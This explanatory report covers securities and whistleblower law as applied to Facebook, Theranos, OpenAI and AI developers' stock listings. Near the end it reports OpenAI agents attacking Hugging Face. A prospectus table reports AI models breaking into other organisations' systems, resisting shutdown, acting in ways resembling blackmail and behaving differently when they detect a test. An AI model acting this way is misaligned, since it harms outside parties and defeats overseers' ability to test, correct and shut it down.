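Award totals vary widely because a few large cases dominate them. One person received $279 million in 2023. The number of tips is a poor measure of how many employees come forward, because two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and only 11 percent of all tips that year were about corporate disclosures and finances. Whistleblower lawyers blame artificial intelligence for a recent surge in tips (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*).

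The fall in enforcement probably matters more to someone in Haugen's position. Less than 7 percent of the 235 stand-alone cases in 2026, or at most sixteen, were against public companies or their subsidiaries, according to The Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins says that the number of cases is not the best measure of the agency's work. The SEC also dropped its 1972 policy of refusing to settle with defendants who publicly denied its allegations, so a company can now pay a penalty and still publicly deny wrongdoing.

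### Gag agreements and retaliation

Many employees sign agreements to keep company information secret. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement can break the rule even if the company never uses it against anyone. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015 against KBR, an engineering company that had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interviews without its lawyers' approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had silenced. In 2024 whistleblowers cited the same rule in a letter to the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements.

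Protection against being fired is narrower. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, lost his job after reporting suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that set up the whistleblower programme, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Act lets them sue in federal court for double back pay. Someone who reports only to a manager usually has to rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which mainly covers listed companies and requires a complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days.

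The decision gives employees a reason to go to the SEC early, although the award rules encourage them to try the company first. It also explains Tye's advice. Haugen had already left Facebook, so it was unclear whether the protection covered her. Tye expected courts to extend it to former employees, as some had done under other whistleblower laws. He also noted that Facebook's confidentiality agreement recognised her right to talk to the SEC and Congress.

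None of this gave her a right to hand documents to the Wall Street Journal, which she also did. Facebook had not taken legal action against her by the time she testified in October 2021. It isn't clear whether the SEC filings deterred the company or it did not want to sue a witness whom senators of both parties were praising. By then Whistleblower Aid had spent more than $250,000 on her case, an amount few employees could afford.

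### What the complaints contained

Haugen's lawyers had filed at least eight complaints by October 2021, when CBS News published them in *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. They filed two more in February 2022, on misinformation about climate change and covid-19, according to The Hill's *Facebook whistleblower alleges company misled investors on climate, COVID-19 misinformation*. Each complaint compared Facebook's public statements on a subject with its internal research. The lawyers took the statements from SEC filings, testimony to Congress, online posts and press coverage.

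The five-page complaint about teenagers focused on Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress in March 2021, when he said he did not believe that his platform harmed children. The lawyers countered by quoting Facebook's own research on Instagram, which it owns. In that research, 13.5 percent of teenage girls on Instagram said the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and 17 percent said the same of eating problems such as anorexia. One internal summary read, "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls."

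Facebook replied that the lawyers had picked out the worst findings. It said that girls who were already struggling reported that Instagram made them feel better rather than worse on 11 of 12 aspects of well-being. It also said that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image issues, and that some of the studies had very small samples. Neil Potts, a Facebook vice president, conceded to NPR that body image was the exception, and that girls felt worse about it after leaving the sites, according to Alabama Public Radio (2021).

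The complaint did not depend on showing that Instagram caused teenagers' distress. Facebook was right that the research, which relied on what teenagers said about themselves, could not prove this. But Zuckerberg had also told Congress that the research his company had seen showed that using social apps to connect with people could have benefits for mental health. Mentioning only the favourable research risks telling a half-truth, so this statement was easier to attack than his opinion that the platform was harmless. The lawyers would still have needed to show that he knew of the unfavourable results. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had cited the Instagram research in a 2020 presentation to him.

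The complaint about hate speech depended on the difference between two percentages that are easy to confuse. Facebook stated in its transparency reports that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found more than 90 percent before any user reported it. Haugen's lawyers quoted internal estimates that Facebook removed as little as 3 to 5 percent of all hate speech. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages. Facebook removes 50 of them, including 47 that its software found before anyone complained. The company can truthfully report a rate of 94 percent while 950 messages stay up.

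Guy Rosen, the vice president responsible for this work, responded with a third measure, saying that hate speech made up 0.05 percent of what people saw on Facebook, or five views in every 10,000, down by about half in nine months. That is arguably the best measure of what users experience, but citing it does not rebut the allegation that the company had advertised the 90 percent figure to people who would misunderstand it.

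One of those audiences was Facebook's shareholders. Before the 2021 annual meeting, some of them proposed a review of how the company handled hateful and false content. Facebook urged shareholders to reject the proposal as unnecessary and cited its success at finding hate speech on its own, according to Just Security's *SEC Complaints Fallout from the Facebook Files*. Misleading shareholders about a proposal before they vote on it is very close to the situation for which the Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries*. But Haugen told the Senate that Zuckerberg controlled more than 55 percent of the votes, so accurate figures on hate speech could not have changed the result.

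The complaint about user numbers came closest to an ordinary fraud claim. Facebook sold advertising partly by the number of people who would see it. Haugen's lawyers alleged that it counted people with several accounts more than once and so overcharged advertisers. In one internal message, an employee asked whether Facebook would owe a penalty if it had promised to reach 900,000 people and had reached 900,000 accounts belonging to 800,000 people. Most of the company's income came from advertising, so investors had an obvious interest in the answer. The other complaints alleged that Facebook:

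- failed to control violent and extremist content before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021;
- lacked the language skills to control incitement in many countries;
- exempted many prominent users from its rules while claiming to apply them equally;
- promoted divisive posts through a 2018 change in how it ranked them, which it had presented as good for friends and families;
- knew that traffickers were using its platforms to recruit and exploit domestic workers.

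The lawyers gave the SEC three reasons why investors would care about harm to teenagers. Parents and teenagers who knew the truth might leave, which would reduce advertising revenue. Regulators might intervene. Some investors would refuse on ethical grounds to own the shares. The first two are ordinary financial arguments. The ethical argument is weaker, because the legal test concerns a reasonable investor, and courts have generally taken that to mean someone interested in financial returns. The lawyers still repeated it in the 2022 complaints, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo.

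### The press and Congress

The Wall Street Journal published its first article based on Haugen's documents on 13 September 2021. She revealed her name on CBS three weeks later and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. Later that month, 17 American news organisations reported on redacted copies that her lawyers had given to Congress, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. Zuckerberg wrote a response suggesting that journalists were choosing documents to create a false picture.

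The SEC published none of this material, because it keeps tips confidential. Haugen's disclosures reached the public because she also went to the press and to Congress, and CBS obtained the complaints from a source in Congress. *Pressure on SEC to Investigate Facebook Mounts Following New Whistleblower Allegations*, from Whistleblower Network News, describes how a group of lawyers and campaigners had been filing anonymous SEC complaints about Facebook since 2017. These earlier whistleblower complaints drew far less attention, but they also rested on different evidence, so publicity was not the only difference.

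Publication had effects within weeks. On 27 September Facebook suspended its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Three days later its head of safety, Antigone Davis, told a Senate hearing that the research was "not a bombshell". At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had sued tobacco companies as Connecticut's attorney general, compared the research to the tobacco industry's concealed files. He called on the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

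Harvard University also created a public archive of the documents, and researchers at its Shorenstein Center identified 19 internal studies among the papers that accompanied the SEC complaints. They published the studies' methods and findings, along with 70 recommendations based on them. Few outsiders had been able to examine a social media company's research on young people in such detail.

### No public case from the SEC

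The SEC has not announced any enforcement action based on Haugen's complaints, and in 2021 it declined to tell CBS whether it was investigating. Some inquiry probably took place, because Haugen told Congress that the agency was taking the matter seriously, and Meta disclosed in its annual report for 2021 that governments were investigating a former employee's allegations. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Meta in April 2025 how many SEC investigations it had faced, and complained in July 2026 that the company still had not fully answered (Grassley 2026).

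The SEC normally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, so it can no longer seek one over Zuckerberg's March 2021 testimony unless Meta agreed to extend the deadline. It has longer to recover profits from intentional fraud. Haugen cannot collect a whistleblower award without a successful SEC action, even if state governments win money from Meta.

The SEC was filing far more cases against public companies when Haugen came forward, so its recent retreat from such cases does not fully explain why it brought none over her complaints. They were also harder to turn into charges than the "could happen" warnings behind the 2019 settlement. For most of them, investigators had to decide whether a general assurance or a carefully defined percentage was misleading, and whether anyone would have valued a trillion-dollar company differently as a result. The complaint about user numbers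 had less of this weakness, but the SEC brought no case over it either and has not explained why.

### The Ohio pension fund's suit

Investors sued on 12 November 2021, two months after the first article. The Ohio Public Employees Retirement System and a Danish pension fund lead the case on behalf of people who bought Facebook shares between April and October that year. The investors allege that Facebook falsely claimed to apply its content rules evenly and to protect children, according to *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by their law firm, BLB&G. Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, said the revelations had cost investors more than $100 billion.

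Haugen's documents put many of Meta's internal records in the newspapers, so these investors had evidence that most lack when they write a complaint. They still waited almost three years to get past Meta's motion to dismiss. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) came more than a year after the hearing. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the claims over some statements but found that the investors had adequately alleged that others were false or misleading. She also found their allegations of intent and of losses caused by the fraud adequate (Mondaq's *Northern District of California Pares Claims in Putative Class Action*).

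The case was in discovery at the start of 2026, with no verdict or settlement. If it continues, the investors will have to show how much of the fall in the share price the revelations caused. Facebook's shares fell nearly 5 percent on 4 October 2021, the first trading day after Haugen's television interview. But Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp also went offline for more than five hours that day, and technology shares fell generally. Meta's experts will probably attribute much of the drop to the outage and the wider fall.

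### The states and consumer law

In May 2021, months before the leak, 44 state attorneys general had already urged Facebook to abandon its plan for a children's version of Instagram. After the articles appeared, 52 attorneys general wrote to the senators holding the hearings, and in November 2021 a coalition announced an investigation. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and several others sued in their own courts. The states' claims rested mainly on consumer protection and children's privacy law, so they did not need to show that any of this mattered to investors.

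Haugen's documents were only part of the states' evidence, since the states could also subpoena Meta. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, consulted for the states that sued, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2023), a campaign group. Tennessee's Attorney General alleged in a separate suit that Zuckerberg and other leaders repeatedly refused to pay for measures that would have reduced known harms. New Mexico's investigators had also used decoy accounts to pose as children.

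In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and awarded the state $375 million. This was less than a quarter of one percent of Meta's 2024 revenue, so even a large verdict in one state might not be material to an investor, but the total from dozens of similar suits could be. Meta is still contesting those suits. It petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court after Nevada's highest court refused to stop that state's suits (Meta, *Appendix to Petition*, 2026).

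These suits would probably have happened without any complaint to the SEC. The states learned of the research when everyone else did, then used their own powers to obtain more. Securities law made a clearer difference to Haugen, since it gave her a lawful way to hand over the documents and some protection for doing so. It also allowed the pension funds to sue, but they relied on what the press had published and could have sued even if she had not gone to the SEC.

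### Meta's research afterwards

Facebook began restricting information inside the company almost immediately. In October 2021 the New York Times reported that Facebook was making some internal discussion groups on safety private to limit leaks. Jon Swaine and Naomi Nix of the Washington Post reported in 2025 that, about six weeks after the leak, Meta had also proposed new rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment. Staff were advised to involve lawyers, which could keep the work confidential under attorney-client privilege, or to describe their findings more vaguely.

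The Post's report drew on a disclosure by six current and former employees to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. They said Meta had deleted or altered research showing that children encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence in its virtual reality products, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025). A letter from U.S. senators described an allegation that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image, the subjects that had caused Facebook the most trouble in 2021. In a 2023 message, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher not to collect data showing that children were using Meta's headsets, citing "regulatory concerns".

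Meta told the Post that the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, some of them about young people's safety. The employees' account and Meta's count could both be true, because a company can approve many studies and still keep certain questions out of them. The lawyer's message is stronger evidence than the employees' recollections, but it concerns one product and a privacy law that penalises companies for knowingly collecting children's data. Nobody has published a comparable count of Instagram's research before and after 2021, so it is unclear whether Meta now studies harm less or only writes about it more cautiously.

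The company has also become better at finding leakers. Lawyers for two of the six, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, told senators in July 2026 that Meta marks documents with codes that identify each employee who opens them. DeFriez had complained that the personnel department deleted his internal post about the Post's article. Meta dismissed him in January 2026 and Sevedge in May. Meta told DeFriez that it had eliminated his job in a reorganisation. The lawyers say it was punishing both men for talking to Congress. Under *Digital Realty*, their right to sue under the Dodd-Frank Act may depend on whether they had also reported a suspected securities violation to the SEC before they lost their jobs.

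## How much of this law reaches an AI developer that is still private?

Exxon, Alphabet and Meta were listed companies when investors accused them of hiding risks, so each had a public share price that could fall and annual reports that a judge could check. OpenAI has neither yet, but it sells shares, and much of investor-fraud law applies to anyone who does.

### OpenAI's plans to list

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. It said a listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

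Sam Altman gave a more specific reason for not going public in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought the safety situation made it an "ill-advised moment" to list (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Later that month he told reporters that OpenAI first had to be able to make "confident safety claims" about its models, and that he did not want the extra pressure of a listing while it worked on them. He also thought it would be bad for the world if OpenAI waited too long (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe*).

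Money probably played a part too. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. By December it was seeking at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, had said in November that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027 (Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*, 2026).

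Altman has a point about the pressure of being listed, since a public company that delays a model for safety reasons has to explain the lost sales to the market every quarter. But delaying a listing also postpones the first document in which OpenAI would have to describe its risks to the public. The SEC's staff review a draft prospectus in private, and the company need not publish it until fifteen days before it starts marketing the shares. If OpenAI dropped its plans to list, the draft might never be published.

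For now, outsiders learn about OpenAI's business from leaks. In early December the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had about $50 billion in annualised revenue, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook (reprinted in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026)). Journalists with good sources can get sales figures this way, but safety test results rarely leak in such precise form.

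### What applies without a listing

| | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Yes, when someone buys or sells its securities | Yes |
| Martin Act | Yes, if it offers or sells securities in or from New York | Yes |
| State consumer law | Yes | Yes |
| SEC whistleblower programme | Yes, but staff who report only to a manager have little federal protection | Yes, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects many staff who report internally |
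| Regular public reports | No, unless it has too many shareholders | Yes |
| Liability for a prospectus under Section 11 | No | Yes, to buyers of the newly registered shares |
| Presumption that the share price reflects public statements | No, in practice | Usually |

The state suits against OpenAI show that under consumer law it matters little whether a company is publicly listed. Texas also wants to hold Altman personally liable, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026).

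Rule 10b-5 applies to sales of securities by private companies, including OpenAI. Each OpenAI financing round is such a sale, and the rule also covers employees' sales of their shares to outside investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was still raising money in December, so a misleading answer to an investor's question about safety testing could be "in connection with" a sale, as the rule requires.

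Private companies have less legal protection for their forecasts than listed ones, because Congress limited the 1995 safe harbour to companies that file regular reports with the SEC. OpenAI has told investors that it expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). If that forecast were dishonest, OpenAI could not rely on the safe harbour, though courts would still consider any specific warnings it had given.

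The biggest gap is in the documents a company must provide. A private company usually sells shares under an exemption in Regulation D, another set of SEC rules. If every buyer is an "accredited investor", the exemption does not require the company to give them any particular information. Accredited investors include most institutions, and individuals with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. The company files a short public notice, Form D, which lists the size of the sale and the names of the company's executives but nothing about its products.

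Employees may have a better right to information than investors do. Under Rule 701, which many private companies use to pay staff in shares, a company that issues more than $10 million in shares in a year must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. In 2018 the SEC fined Credit Karma, then a private company, $160,000 for failing to do this. Staff normally have to keep the information confidential, and the rule does not specify how detailed the description of risks must be.

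### Staying private with thousands of investors

A company cannot avoid public reports indefinitely just by staying off the stock exchange. Under Section 12(g) of the 1934 Act, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register its shares with the SEC and start reporting if, at the end of its financial year, one class of its shares has:

- 2,000 holders of record, or
- 500 holders of record who are not accredited investors.

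Congress set the limit at 500 holders of any kind in 1964, which helped push Google to list in 2004 and Facebook in 2012. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit and excluded people who had received their shares as pay in exempt transactions. A company can therefore have several thousand employees with shares and stay well below the limit.

The limit is weaker still because it counts only holders "of record". The SEC counts the names in the company's own register, and a fund counts as one holder however many people have put money into it. Suppose 3,000 of a bank's clients each want to invest $1 million in an AI developer. If they buy the shares directly, the company has 3,000 new holders and must start reporting, but if the bank pools their money in three funds, the company has only three new holders.

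OpenAI has raised money from individuals on this scale. The company said that more than $3 billion of its March round came from private investors through banks, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026). If the banks pooled that money, as they often do, those investors added very little to the count.

The SEC can count a fund's investors individually if the company knows, or has reason to know, that they are using the fund mainly to get around the limit. This is hard to prove because pooling money can also lower costs and simplify paperwork. In January 2011, when Facebook was close to the old limit, Goldman Sachs planned a fund that would let its clients invest up to $1.5 billion in the company. Critics called the plan an evasion. Goldman withdrew the offer to its American clients, blaming the intense press coverage, and the SEC never had to rule on the question. When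 Gary Gensler chaired the SEC, from 2021 to January 2025, the agency planned to revise how it counts holders but never published a proposal.

Pooling also separates the people who bear the risk from the AI developer that knows about it. The developer answers the fund manager's questions, but a client may see only the manager's summary. If that summary is misleading, the client's claim may be against the manager and not the developer.

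### Theranos

Theranos is the best-known example of fraud law applied to a private company. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed that its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but Theranos used its own device for only about a dozen kinds of test and ran the rest on other companies' machines. It raised more than $700 million, and investors valued it at about $9 billion.

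In March 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, Holmes and the company's former president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, with fraud. It alleged that Theranos had told investors that the US military was using its technology in Afghanistan and that the company would bring in more than $100 million in revenue in 2014. The military had never used it there, and revenue that year was a little over $100,000. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. She paid $500,000, gave up voting control of the company and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as a director or officer of a public company.

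Federal prosecutors then charged Holmes and Balwani with wire fraud, which covers schemes to get money or property by deception through electronic communications. The charges covered alleged fraud against both investors and patients. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four investor counts, acquitted her on the four patient counts it considered, and could not agree on three more investor counts.

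Patients arguably suffered worse harm than investors. One testified that a Theranos test wrongly indicated she was miscarrying, and another that a test wrongly suggested she had HIV. But wire fraud is a crime against property, so prosecutors had to prove that Holmes meant to cheat patients out of the money they paid, which was often less than $50 a test. They did not have to prove that the tests were dangerous. Judge Edward Davila limited what patients could say about their distress because it had little to do with whether Holmes meant to cheat them.

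The evidence of intent was also much stronger for investors. Holmes met them in person. She added the logos of the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough to reports the companies had not approved, and sent those reports to some investors. One of the wire transfers in the investor counts was for almost $100 million. Most patients had only seen advertisements or visited a pharmacy, and jurors had to infer what Holmes intended towards people she had never met.

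Still, in July 2022 a different jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts against him, including those about patients. Balwani had overseen the laboratory, so he was closer to the faulty results. Patients in Arizona got their money back through consumer law instead. In a 2017 settlement with the state's attorney general, Theranos paid $4.65 million to about 76,000 customers.

Investor-fraud law punished the Theranos deception but did not uncover it. Two former employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, talked to John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal, and Cheung also wrote to the federal laboratory regulator. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015, more than two years before the SEC's charges. Some investors had put in tens of millions of dollars without seeing audited accounts.

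The SEC has applied the same law to small AI companies. In April 2025 it charged Albert Saniger, founder of the private company Nate, with raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed purchases in its shopping app. According to the agency, contract workers completed most of the purchases by hand. Both Nate and Theranos allegedly claimed that their technology could do something it could not, and a product that doesn't work is an obvious reason not to invest. But an AI developer that hides the results of safety tests may have a product that works very well, so investors would have to show that the hidden danger made the company less valuable.

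### What the SEC has asked OpenAI

The SEC has already used its powers against OpenAI. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and reinstated him within days. The SEC subpoenaed OpenAI the next month. The agency was studying Altman's internal communications to find out whether the company had misled investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024).

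OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or statements to investors. The SEC has announced no charges and has not said what it found, so the public learned almost nothing from the subpoena.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former staff from it. On 1 July lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gensler, referring to a formal complaint they had recently filed with the SEC. Senator Charles Grassley's office gave the press a copy of the letter, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate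 the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024).

The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements had barred staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any whistleblower award (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns*, 2024). It urged the SEC's commissioners to approve an investigation immediately, citing the risks of deploying AI irresponsibly (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). Grassley also wrote to OpenAI, concerned that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators.

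OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It published its policy on raising concerns that October. The whistleblower policy does not fully answer the complaint, because a separate policy may not cure a signed clause that breaks Rule 21F-17.

The SEC had enforced the rule against private companies before. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, paid $225,000 to settle charges over severance agreements that let former staff file complaints with the agency but made them give up any award for doing so. The SEC considered this a violation even though the agreements did not forbid anyone to talk, since the award is a large part of the reason to come forward. Later that month the investment firm D. E. Shaw, also private,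 paid $10 million over agreements whose confidentiality terms made no exception for reports to the SEC.

The OpenAI complaint was therefore one of the simplest anyone could bring to the SEC. It required no proof that a statement was material or that anyone had lost money, and the main evidence was the text of the contracts. The SEC has announced no action in more than two years. A fine on the scale of Monolith's would be trivial for OpenAI, but an order to notify former staff of their rights might encourage some of them to talk.

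Even then, the programme would do little for an employee whose only concern is that a model is dangerous. Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect people who report AI dangers directly.

### Why investors in private companies rarely sue

Few investors in private companies bring fraud suits, even though Rule 10b-5 protects them.

Before buying, large investors can question executives and ask for documents, and some negotiate a right to further information afterwards. This access makes it harder for them to claim later that someone deceived them, because courts expect professional investors to ask about obvious risks. Each investor also has to prove that it relied on the deception.

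Many share purchase agreements make a fraud claim harder to win by including a "non-reliance" clause, in which the buyer agrees that it relied only on the written assurances in the contract. Suppose Northmere's chief executive lies to a venture fund over dinner, saying that nobody can trick the company's agent into misdirecting a payment, and the contract says nothing about security. The clause may defeat the fund's claim. The 1934 Act bars investors from waiving its protections, but federal appeals courts disagree about how that affects these clauses. Some treat a specific clause as close to conclusive between professional parties, while others treat it as one piece of evidence that the buyer did not reasonably rely on anything else.

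Investors also need a loss, and OpenAI's have mostly had gains. They valued it at $157 billion in October 2024 and $852 billion in March 2026. If OpenAI listed at its reduced target of $1.25 trillion, the March investors would be ahead by more than 40 percent on paper, before allowing for new shares. They would have no economic loss to sue over, even if OpenAI had hidden an alarming test result from them. But two investors thought OpenAI might have to list below that target if the market turned, according to finanzen.ch. If the share price fell below what people paid in the latest round, they would have losses and a prospectus to compare with what OpenAI had told them.

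Finally, venture funds depend on founders letting them invest in future deals. Suing one founder may discourage others from accepting the fund's money, and the fund may still own shares whose value the lawsuit would reduce.

When such investors do sue, the dispute often moves out of public view. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, sued Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in August 2017, when Uber was still private. The firm alleged that he had hidden serious misconduct at the company to win Benchmark's consent to new board seats. Within three weeks a Delaware judge sent the dispute to arbitration, which is confidential, and Benchmark dropped the case in January 2018 as part of a deal that brought in a new investor.

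A lawsuit by the investment fund Partner Fund Management made more information public. The fund had put about $96 million into Theranos and sued in 2016, after the newspaper articles. Court filings in the case showed that Theranos had secretly bought commercial laboratory equipment through a shell company. The fund settled the next year, before trial.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit has produced more sworn evidence about OpenAI's safety decisions than any investor's lawsuit. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He sued in federal court in 2024 to undo its conversion into a for-profit business. Because he was a donor, not a shareholder, the claims that reached trial concerned charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the 1995 freeze on discovery in securities cases did not apply to them.

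In October 2025 Elon Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had voted to fire Sam Altman. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a 52-page memo to the board's independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The transcript became public within weeks.

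At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, jurors heard Murati's testimony on video. She said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from review by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that checks models before release.

Murati gave a sworn account of a particular decision. Her account would not be enough for an investor's fraud claim, because Altman made the alleged statement to a colleague. The investor would also need a statement OpenAI made to its shareholders, such as an assurance that every model goes through the review. But the investor would know from Murati's account which records to ask for.

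The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case in May, according to ABC News. The jury never decided who was telling the truth about safety, but the testimony was public by then. Few people could bring a similar suit, since Musk had the money to litigate for two years and owned a competing AI company that stood to gain from OpenAI's difficulties.

The trial also covered Altman's personal investments, some of them in companies that do business with OpenAI. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about them, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. On 12 May, during the trial, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise any filing OpenAI made before a listing. They wanted the company to disclose what its board had concluded about Altman's candour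 in November 2023, as Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* reports. Their letter was about conflicts of interest, but a full answer could also cover safety. The SEC's staff can press OpenAI on this when they review its draft filing, and they normally publish such correspondence only after the company has listed.

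## What did AI developers disclose when they went public?

Two large AI developers joined the stock market in 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, listed in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft prospectus. It published the prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

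Anthropic had already published a good deal of its safety research, though securities law had never required it to. Investors could therefore compare these voluntary publications with what the company wrote under threat of liability.

### What a listing adds

Going public mainly adds liability under Section 11 of the 1933 Act for the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Buyers can sue if the statement was materially misleading or incomplete when it took effect, without having to show that the company was careless or dishonest. Most do not have to show that they read the document. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

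The directors, the executives who sign the statement and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, but they have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore question the company closely before the sale, and their lawyers tend to add warnings.

Investors can't recover anything they paid above the offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and in the last week of November the price briefly fell to just under $74, according to the Swiss news agency AWP. If the prospectus had hidden a material fact, someone who bought at $83 and sold at $74 could claim $9 a share. Someone who bought on the exchange at $100 and sold at $74 would have lost $26 but could still claim only $9. Anthropic could reduce both claims by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology shares, caused part of the drop. By early December the shares were trading almost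 50 percent above $83, so buyers who still held them had no loss to claim.

Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered sale, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). This is easy while only those shares are trading, but very hard once employees and early investors start selling their own, often about six months after the listing. In any case, the right to sue ends three years after the offering.

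After listing, the company has to file regular reports that private companies do not. Anthropic's first annual report, for 2026, is due by the end of March 2027. The company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, such as signing a major contract or losing its chief executive. The SEC's list of events does not include dangerous test results. Since December 2023 it has included material cybersecurity incidents, but the SEC defines those as incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information, so the rule does not clearly apply if a company's AI breaks into someone else's computers.

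### What was new in Anthropic's prospectus

Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The public version contained more risk factors than a confidential version seen by Reuters, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A company must eventually publish its confidential drafts, so anyone can check what it added. The SEC's questions about the drafts normally become public at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which here means mid-December at the earliest.

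Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also describe the main passages on safety. Much of the material in those passages was already public, some of it in system cards, the technical reports that Anthropic publishes with new models.

| What Anthropic told investors | How much was already public |
|---|---|
| It had put off training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft | Apparently new |
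| Its indicators might reveal a sharp acceleration in AI development only after it had happened | A general warning, but a specific one about its own measurements |
| Four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests | Incident reports of July and September 2026 |
| Models had resisted shutdown and behaved in ways resembling blackmail | System card and research from 2025 |
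| Some models change their behaviour when they detect a test | Earlier system cards |
| Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against about 30 targets | Report of November 2025 |
| Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | A general warning its leaders had often given |
| Insurers might be unable to cover a disaster | A general warning |

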